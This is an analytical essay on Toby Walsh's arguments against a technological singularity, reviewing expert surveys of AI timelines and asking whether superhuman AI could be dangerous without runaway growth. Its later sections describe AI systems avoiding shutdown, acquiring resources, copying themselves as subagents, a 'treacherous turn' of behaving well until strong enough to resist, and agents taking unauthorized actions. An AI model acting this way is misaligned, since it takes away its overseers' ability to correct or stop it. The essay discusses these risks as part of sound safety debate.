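The survey was mainly about jobs. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of employment in the United States was at risk from automation within two decades. Their machine-learning program extrapolated from 70 occupations that a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers had classified by hand. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked much larger groups to classify the same 70 occupations. He added a question about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a computer that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

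Three groups answered between 20 January and 5 February 2017:

- 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, held in 2011 and 2015
- 101 robotics experts, who were either Fellows of a professional society or authors from a 2016 conference
- 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public

The survey had eight questions. In each of the first seven, respondents classified ten occupations as at risk or not. In the last, they estimated when the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, choosing from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never". The table gives the median for each group alongside Müller and Bostrom's earlier results.

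| Chance of HLMI | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers | Müller and Bostrom's respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 | 2075 |

These dates look more exact than they are, because respondents could not choose a year such as 2061, and Walsh interpolated between the two nearest options. For example, if 39 per cent of a group chose 2050 or earlier and 64 per cent chose 2075 or earlier, a straight line between the two points reaches 50 per cent in 2061. The experts' dates for a 90 per cent chance are even less reliable, because they lie beyond the last dated option and Walsh does not say what year he assigned to "after 2100".

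People who expected HLMI later generally thought fewer jobs were at risk. On average, AI experts thought 31 of the 70 occupations were at risk, robotics experts 29 and readers 36.5. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* lists some of the largest differences. For instance, 39 per cent of readers but only 12 per cent of experts thought machines might replace economists. It also notes that the job results cover 473 readers instead of 548, for no stated reason.

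Walsh concluded that the public expects HLMI decades too early, or at least decades earlier than experts do. But the non-experts he surveyed were not a random sample of the public. They found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. The article also discussed Frey and Osborne's work. People who finish such an article and answer eight questions may be unusually impressed by AI.

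### Why were Müller and Bostrom's dates earlier?

Müller and Bostrom's respondents put an even chance of HLMI at almost the same date as the readers did, and 21 years earlier than Walsh's AI experts did. Müller and Bostrom had surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Walsh suspected that this sample leaned towards early dates. Only 29 of the 170 came from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. People in this field were trying to build general intelligence, while most AI researchers worked on narrow tasks, so they might be expected to think it was close. This group also had the highest response rate, 65 per cent against 31 per cent overall. Müller and Bostrom had hosted the conferences, so these respondents knew who was surveying them.

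The results for each group only partly support Walsh's explanation. People from the general-intelligence conferences gave 2040 as the year with an even chance, and the most-cited authors gave 2050. The make-up of the sample could therefore account for about ten of the 21 years. It can't explain the gap in the dates for a 90 per cent chance. The most-cited authors gave 2070, five years earlier than Müller and Bostrom's whole sample and 39 years earlier than Walsh's AI experts.

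Part of the remaining gap may come from how the researchers counted "never". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 people answered that the chance of HLMI would never reach 90 per cent, and the published medians exclude those answers. If Walsh counted such answers as later than any date, his medians would be later even if the two groups held the same opinions.

### How Walsh used the results

Walsh cited his survey later in 2017, after Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential threat. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Walsh called Musk's remarks alarmist. He said he had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers and "the majority of them think it will take at ..." to build machines as smart as humans.

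His figures don't quite support that. Half of the AI experts gave HLMI at least an even chance by 2061, which was 44 years away, and the robotics experts' median date for an even chance was 48 years away. His statement fits the results only if "think it will take" means closer to 90 per cent confidence. Half of the AI experts gave HLMI at least a 10 per cent chance by 2035.

The title of Walsh's next book, *2062*, also comes from the survey. According to a review on the blog Mal Warwick on Books, the experts saw a 50 per cent chance of machines as intelligent as us by 2062 and a 90 per cent chance by 2112. His university's press release for the book, *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), overstated this by announcing that, according to the experts, such machines "will be achieved in the year 2062". Neither year appears in Walsh's paper, but he probably combined the two groups of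 experts, because averaging their medians, weighted by group size, gives 2062 and 2112.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had also doubted that Müller and Bostrom's sample was typical. In March 2016, a month after Walsh posted his paper, he wrote to 193 Fellows of the AAAI, and 80 replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks. Etzioni asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Walsh gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

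| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the poll in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". But he had asked the Fellows when they thought superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in the same magazine that Bostrom's case for concern did not depend on superintelligence being close.

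The poll also conflicts less with Müller and Bostrom's survey than Etzioni supposed. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2500. The most-cited authors in their survey gave an even chance of HLMI by 2050 and expected superintelligence to take longer, so most of them could have chosen the same answer. Walsh's forecast of 30 or 40 years also fits that answer. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" disagree with his forecast most clearly. Walsh thought it hard to draw many conclusions from such an ambiguous question with so few answers to choose from.

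### What would happen after machines match people?

All these dates are for reaching a level of ability, so they don't show whether runaway growth would follow. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2100 might think an intelligence explosion would follow within a week. Similarly, Karger and Kuusela (2026) find that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expect progress at different speeds.

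Some surveys did ask what would follow HLMI. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The research group AI Impacts has asked a similar question, about AI vastly better than humans at all professions, in a series of surveys that began in 2016. According to Slate Star Codex, 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted for the first survey replied. The next two, in 2022 and 2023, had 738 and 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the results of all three.

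| Respondents | Median chance within 2 years of HLMI | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, general-intelligence conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The two-year answers are more relevant to Walsh's argument, and they support it. Even the enthusiasts from the general-intelligence conferences thought such a rapid rise was unlikely. The thirty-year answers are hard to interpret, because machines could get far ahead of us in that time through steady work by human researchers. That is roughly what Walsh expects, so he could answer "90 per cent" without accepting a singularity.

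AI Impacts also asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median answer was "even chance", which covered 41 to 60 per cent.

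Tenfold growth in five years means the speed of progress doubles about every 18 months, which would be fast enough to count as an explosion by most standards. But respondents had to assume that AI already does nearly all the research, so their answers don't test Walsh's meta-intelligence argument. Someone who thinks machines will never be good researchers could still agree that the feedback would be strong if they were. The question is also about the speed of technological progress, not the intelligence of machines, and "even chance" is the natural choice for people who have never thought about the matter. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but took the possibility seriously.

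This complicates a remark in Walsh's book *2062*. In the Scroll.in extract, he writes that the people who treat the singularity as inevitable are, "tellingly", usually futurists or philosophers rather than AI researchers. The surveys support him on inevitability, since few of these medians come close to certainty. But he had called a singularity "improbable" in 2016, and the typical researcher gave the argument for one about even odds, so an appeal to expert opinion against the futurists also counts to some extent against Walsh.

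Researchers apparently changed their minds about when machines would match people without becoming more or less confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out, the date for an even chance of HLMI moved 13 years closer. The median answers on what would follow did not change, and since 2016 only one had moved, from 50 to 60 per cent.

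Grace and colleagues also asked researchers whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60 per cent said the second half and 17 per cent said the first. If AI had simply run out of easy gains, as Walsh's fourth argument suggests, we would expect the opposite. But growing research effort may have more than made up for diminishing returns, as with computer chips.

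### Forecasts in 2026

AI Impacts sets a higher bar for HLMI than Walsh does. Its surveys define HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It separately asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The latest results come from December 2024 but were not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarizes them.

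| Survey taken | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the two columns have always been more than fifty years apart. This is surprising because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. AI Impacts does not know why they differ so much. One possible reason is that respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before they answered the question about all occupations.

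Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance of HLMI by a given year. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Walsh asked his experts the first way, which has produced earlier dates in all of AI Impacts' surveys through 2023. If he had asked the second way, they might have given dates well after 2062.

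The 2024 survey went to 19,874 e-mail addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so the respondents had not seen the systems of 2025 and 2026.

Expert opinion has changed before. Müller and Bostrom report a 2006 poll taken at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. Of the 123 people who answered, 81 per cent thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

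In a more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about something easier to check. The survey began on 20 April 2026, and one question used METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but required success in 80 per cent of attempts instead of half. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best model could then manage tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and gave an even chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' date for eight hours was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

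These answers imply that the experts expected progress to slow. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. An intelligence explosion would get it there sooner. But comparing median answers to two questions is a rough method, and the length of a software task is not a measure of intelligence. METR also added a stronger model on 8 May, towards the end of the survey, so people who answered early did not know its result.

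In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about recursive self-improvement. The poll defined this as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, about 26 per cent thought AI already had this ability, 21 per cent expected it within two years, and 35 per cent expected it in three to 25 years. Only 3 per cent answered "never".

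In *2062* Walsh wrote that nobody had built a self-improving machine and that perhaps nobody ever would. Judging by the poll, few researchers now share the second doubt. But only about 6 per cent thought superintelligence already existed, so most of those who believe that AI already improves itself must think that this has not yet produced superintelligence. The sample is small, and "helping to create" is a much looser standard than Anthropic's, which requires full autonomy.

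### How Walsh's own dates changed

Walsh's forecasts moved later as his colleagues' moved earlier. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI between 2046 and 2056. *AI Magazine* reprinted that forecast in autumn 2017, although by then he had surveyed experts, and their dates for a 50% chance of merely human-level machines were later than his for superhuman ones. In *2062*, published in 2018, he wrote that computers would take at least half a century to match humans, and perhaps "a century or more". At a conference for technology managers in Sydney, he said it would take "maybe 50 or 100 years, or ever", according to CIO New Zealand's *‘Don’t worry about existential threat AI might pose’*.

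Half a century from 2018 is 2068, and superhuman AI can't arrive before AI that matches us, so Walsh's forecast for superhuman AI was now at least 12 years later. The survey may have influenced him, but 2068 is later than either expert group's even-chance date. Even so, he attributed the new view to "the majority of my colleagues", much as he had attributed the old one to many of them.

The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave 2042 as the date for a more demanding milestone than matching humans. That date is earlier than even Walsh's original forecast. His remark in September 2026 that superintelligence is "perhaps some distance away" is too vague to show whether he has moved back towards the researchers' view. His doubts about a singularity did not depend on these dates, since he had the same doubts when he expected superhuman AI within 40 years and when he thought it might take more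 than a century.

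## Can superhuman AI be dangerous without runaway growth?

Walsh's six arguments concern how fast machine intelligence will grow, so they give no reason to think that superhuman AI would be safe. If he is right that machine intelligence never runs away, human researchers could still slowly build superhuman AI themselves. A system far enough ahead of people could do harm even if it never improved again.

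Walsh quotes Stephen Hawking's warning that people, who are "limited by slow biological evolution", "couldn't compete" with AI that redesigns itself. This concern doesn't depend on runaway growth. Human brains barely change from one century to the next, so people would also be unable to compete with machines that improved at any steady pace.

### Goals, advantages and access

Superhuman ability is not dangerous by itself. Walsh (2025), in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, points out that human chess has not suffered since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Amateurs now get coaching from chess programs, which have also shown people new ways to play. But a chess program can only choose moves, and its users want it to choose good ones. A dangerous system would need goals that conflict with ours, an advantage over the people trying to stop it,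 and enough access to the outside world to act.

Everitt and colleagues start from Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* that almost any level of intelligence can go with any kind of goal. A very intelligent system whose goal was to compute the digits of π need not decide that this was pointless and switch to another goal. The thesis only establishes that a capable system could have a bad goal. Stuart Russell argues that we should expect one because people are bad at specifying what they want. His usual example is King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food.

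Suppose a system controls 100 units of river water, and its makers tell it to maximize a factory's output but forget to tell it to leave water for the fish. A system that can find ways to divert 60 units leaves 40 for the fish, while one that can divert all 100 leaves none. The goal has the same flaw in both cases, but the more capable system does more damage. That damage is the same whether engineers took a week or forty years to make the system that capable.

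Russell's proposed rule doesn't depend on the speed of progress either. In the Handelsblatt interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) must prove that it is safe and benefits people. He admitted that "safe" is hard to define exactly for AI, though fairly simple to define for an aircraft.

A system with a harmless-sounding goal could still come into conflict with people. Whatever it is trying to do, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gets more resources. Everitt and colleagues call these *instrumental goals*, because they are means to other ends. Self-improvement is another, and the one that could lead to an intelligence explosion. If Walsh is right, a system would gain relatively little from trying to improve itself, but it would still have the same reasons to avoid being switched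 off and to acquire resources. There are exceptions to these instrumental goals. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

Whether a conflict matters depends on who is likely to win. Everitt and colleagues use Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They infer that when two agents have incompatible goals, an agent that is much more intelligent than the other will typically get its way.

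Machines could also have large advantages that don't come from growth. Suppose a program finds flaws in software exactly as well as one skilled person and never gets any better. Its owner runs 10,000 copies, each of which thinks ten times as fast as a person and works 168 hours a week instead of 40. Together they do the work of 420,000 people. The real figure would be lower because some of the work would involve waiting for other computers to respond, but even a much lower figure would be more than most organizations could match.

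Copying also makes a system harder to stop. Everitt and colleagues describe the problem of *subagents*, which a system creates to help with its task. These may be copies of its own code on other machines. If people shut down the original, the copies may keep running and make more copies.

Access is the condition people can control most directly. Eric Drexler, who has written about keeping AI systems specialized, told Everitt and colleagues in 2017 that superhuman AI need not be an agent with its own goals. AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhuman, without any part making long-term plans. Bostrom and Gwern Branwen reply that tools become more useful as people let them do more, so competing organizations may be unable to resist turning them into agents. Bostrom and Branwen seem to have been right so far, since leading AI companies now sell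 agents.

### What slow growth buys

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs, the transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff would give governments and researchers time to test solutions and respond to problems as they arose, while the outcome of a fast one would depend almost entirely on preparations people had already made. All three end in superintelligence, even though a slow takeoff would probably not count as a singularity by Walsh's definition.

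The table shows how much the pace could matter if capability doubles at a steady rate on some reasonable scale, engineers need two years to find and fix a serious fault, and the leading developer is one year ahead of its nearest rival.

| Time for capability to double | Growth while engineers fix the fault | Leader's capability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.3-fold | 1.15 times |
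| 2 years | 2-fold | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 2 times |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 4 times |
| 1 month | About 17 million-fold | About 4,100 times |

With a doubling time of five years, the system is only about a third more capable by the time engineers have fixed it, and the rival is close behind. With a doubling time of one month, the repair comes far too late, and a one-year lead becomes overwhelming. Bostrom worried that such a leader, whether a developer or the AI itself, could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a large enough lead to dominate the world completely. If Walsh is right about runaway growth, people have more time to correct mistakes and are less likely to face a single dominant system. This is a large benefit, so growth rates do matter to safety.

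But extra time helps only if people can see what needs correcting. Bostrom described a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being changed or switched off, and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough to resist. A slow takeoff would give researchers more chances to catch such a system, but they might also come to trust it more if it passed their tests for years.

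People who expect AI to cause disaster differ in how much their case depends on AI improving itself. Nate Soares of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon would be "a death sentence" if developers used anything like modern methods and today's limited understanding of AI. Slower growth would reassure him only if researchers used the time to find better methods or to understand their systems. Connor Leahy, who heads the campaign group Control AI, puts more weight on self-improvement. Stino reports in *Wenn die Maschine sich selbst verbessert* that Leahy thinks humanity could pass the point of no return when AI systems begin to develop themselves without human help, which he expects within 18 months.

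Walsh's arguments are more relevant to Leahy than to Soares. If improvements soon became too hard to find, AI systems could take over their own development without getting far ahead of us, and Leahy's point of no return might come much later. But Leahy expects harm because AI may be indifferent to us, like a builder who flattens an anthill to make a car park. The builder is a threat to the ants because he is already far ahead of them and wants the land, not because his intelligence is growing quickly.

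### Walsh's reasons not to worry

Walsh suggested in 2016 that AI's effects might be "less dramatic" without a singularity. This is partly right, because a slower transition would be easier. If machines took forty years to learn most intellectual work, many people could finish their careers before a machine replaced them, and schools could change what they teach. But at the end of that time, machines could do just as much as if they had learned the work in four years.

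Walsh never claimed that AI would be harmless without a singularity. In 2016 he named two dangers, its effect on work and its use in war. Everitt and colleagues also warn that AGI could cause substantial problems without a singularity, through social manipulation, new kinds of warfare and shifts in power. By 2025 the public debate was about extinction, and Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of it at 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years. In *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity* (2025), Walsh explained why he was not worried.

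Walsh wrote that once machines match us, it would be "conceited" to think they won't surpass us. Hinton had argued that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Walsh answered that babies control their parents, and that American presidents are not smarter than all their citizens. But he granted that Hinton had a point, because apes and ants now depend on our goodwill. The example of babies supports Hinton more than Walsh. Babies control their parents because evolution has made parents care about them, and nobody yet knows how to make sure a machine will care about us.

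Walsh then gave three reasons for his lack of concern. The weakest is that intelligence brings wisdom and humility, because the smartest people know how little they know. Awareness of its own limits will help a system avoid careless mistakes, but it will not necessarily change the system's goals. A burglar who realizes how little he knows about alarms, for example, will plan more carefully. Walsh himself does not seem to rely on greater intelligence making machines good. UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity* quotes him at the 2025 Sydney Writers' Festival: "We have to align AI with our values."

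He also argued that superintelligence already exists. No individual knows how to build a nuclear power station, but groups of people do, and their collective intelligence has not ended human affairs. This is a useful correction to the idea that a machine surpasses humanity as soon as it surpasses every individual. A single system slightly better than the best engineer would still know less than a large engineering company. However, a developer that can run thousands of copies of that system has a collective of its own. Companies are also made up of people, who need food and clean air, and who can resign or talk to a journalist. A company could do something terrible only if many of them cooperated, whereas copies of one program might all have the same flawed goal.

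Walsh's third reason is that competition keeps collective intelligence in check, as Apple and Samsung restrain each other. This depends on his being right that there will be no runaway growth, because competition between AI systems can work only if they are reasonably well matched. The table shows how quickly a small lead could grow if capability doubled every month. His argument is much stronger without runaway growth, but even then people benefit only if some of the competing systems act in their interest. Apes, for example, are no safer because companies and countries compete with each other.

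Walsh admitted that competition isn't enough and that governments will have to regulate AI, as they did cars and mobile phones. Slow growth helps with this too, because laws take years to write and longer to enforce. But he found it worrying that companies and countries have strong financial and geopolitical reasons to win the "AI race" and ignore the risks.

Walsh introduced his three reasons with the words "Putting agency aside", which is the most important qualification in the essay. By *agency* he meant the ability to act in the world, and he thought it would be "very irresponsible" to give AI agency over critical infrastructure or the ability to synthesize harmful DNA. He pointed out that infrastructure operators already have to protect their systems against human attackers. His reassurance therefore depends partly on people withholding agency from AI, and he found it "especially troubling"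 that companies such as OpenAI were already building agents.

He repeated the three reasons in Big Issue's *Will AI be the end of humanity?*, where he also wrote that he might now change the title of *2062* to *2042*. He therefore expected machines to overtake us about twenty years sooner than before, but he was no more afraid of them.

### Intelligence and power

Walsh also argued, in July 2025 and again in September 2026, that intelligent people overestimate the importance of intelligence and that the real risk is power. In 2025 he wrote that AGI will not overthrow existing power structures because it will have to exist within them, and that "My AGI is going to be competing against your AGI."

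He applied this to extinction in the CNA commentary of September 2026, after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Walsh listed five ways this might happen, in what he considered increasing order of probability:

1. A superintelligence does something that we are not intelligent enough to foresee.
2. A system designed to make paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips.
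3. A superintelligence releases a new bioweapon.
4. AI starts a nuclear war, either by getting into the command system or by giving the military false intelligence.
5. AI causes job losses, misinformation and political division until society breaks down.

Bostrom's paperclip scenario is an extreme case of Russell's problem of a badly specified goal. Walsh replies that the system would need planning permission for its factories, and that even if it got permission, interest groups would take it to court and environmental activists would block the bulldozers. He compares this resistance with the growing opposition to data centres.

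The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter define it so that a gain in intelligence is close to a gain in power. Walsh means something more like skill at reasoning, which has no effect without money, machinery or other people's help. He is right that such skill does not guarantee success against an opponent with more resources. A grandmaster who starts a game without a queen may lose to a good club player. But people who start with little power sometimes gain a lot of it by making money, finding allies or deceiving others, and a system that was better than the best humans at those things could do the same.

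The obstacles Walsh describes also work best against projects that happen in the open and need permission. An attack on a power grid through its software, one of the scenarios in his February 2025 essay, needs no planning permission. In 2026, AI agents took unauthorized actions on real computer systems without any intelligence explosion. This shows that AI with enough access can get past some of the restrictions people put on it well before it is superhuman across most intellectual work. It does not show that people would be unable to stop a superhuman system, because these agents fell short of that level and people found out what they had done. It also does not show that people would always find out, since we don't hear about cases nobody notices.

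Biology may slow AI down less than planning law does. In the CNA commentary, Walsh describes how researchers at Stanford spent at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars to design 16 new viruses with an AI model, send the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory and receive the viruses in test tubes. In 2025 he had taken comfort from the safeguards against ordering harmful DNA. The ease of the Stanford process worried him, but he doesn't claim that the viruses could infect people, so they are not evidence that those safeguards failed.

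He answers that a virus is unlikely to kill everyone, because viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly. There are exceptions, such as smallpox, which spread from person to person and killed about three in ten of those who caught it. The tendency also describes viruses that evolved, and someone designing a virus might try to make it both contagious and deadly.

Throughout the list, Walsh judges dangers by whether they would kill every human being. He counts the fall in nuclear stockpiles as good news, although he thinks the remaining weapons could still kill perhaps half of us. He has a fair case that extinction is hard to bring about, but superhuman AI could be extremely dangerous without killing everyone.

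His ranking also supports the claim that danger doesn't depend on runaway growth. He considers social breakdown the most probable of the five scenarios, and it requires neither superintelligence nor runaway growth. An AI system that fed false intelligence to an army might not need to be superhuman either. Walsh ends the commentary by saying there are "some things to be worried about for sure", but that he hopes people won't be too worried.

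### *God AI*

Walsh's book *God AI*, which came out in the same month, discusses extinction at greater length. In the description reproduced by the bookshop Harry Hartog, the publisher asks what happens "when AI hits the singularity" and can recursively improve itself. But this is marketing copy, and Walsh seems less certain, judging by the reviews.

*Centaurs or Idols?*, Insights Magazine's review of a book by Walsh, reports that he sees real potential for exponential growth in AI, because language models can help train themselves and computers can work on improving themselves all day. If this summary is accurate, he has moved some way from his 2016 position. But he also argues in the book that doomsday scenarios overestimate how far AI can improve. He thinks limits on resources and computing speed may hold it back, and that companies can't simply keep building inefficient data centres.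 These arguments closely resemble his 2016 ones about diminishing returns and the limits of intelligence. The reviewer found the book equivocal and complained that Walsh repeats the claims of AI's promoters and then wonders whether they are overstated.

Browne, reviewing the book for The Point (2026), reports that Walsh gives several reasons why general and superhuman intelligence might be out of reach, but still expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime. One of his reasons for doubt is that bees are intelligent in their way, yet we don't imagine that they could create something smarter than a bee. This is a more vivid version of his 2016 question of whether we are clever enough to start a singularity. But people, unlike bees, have already built machines that outperform them at some tasks, such as chess.

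Browne thinks the chapter on existential threats is the weakest, because Walsh concentrates on dangers that could kill everyone, such as cobalt bombs, and neglects wars, famines and diseases that could kill millions or billions. Walsh's later chapters cover harms that don't require superhuman AI. Browne writes that AI doesn't have to be as smart as a human to bomb a school, take someone's job or report a democratic activist to the secret police. According to Insights Magazine, Walsh thinks AI is more likely to be a tool of our oppressors than to become the oppressor itself.

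Walsh seems more pessimistic about AI's access to critical systems in the book than he was in 2025, when he wrote that existing safeguards could keep AI away from them. According to Insights Magazine, he now argues that AI is becoming so deeply embedded in our systems that we can no longer count on switching it off. A slow takeoff could make this worse, because organizations would have decades to become dependent on AI before it surpassed the people meant to supervise it.
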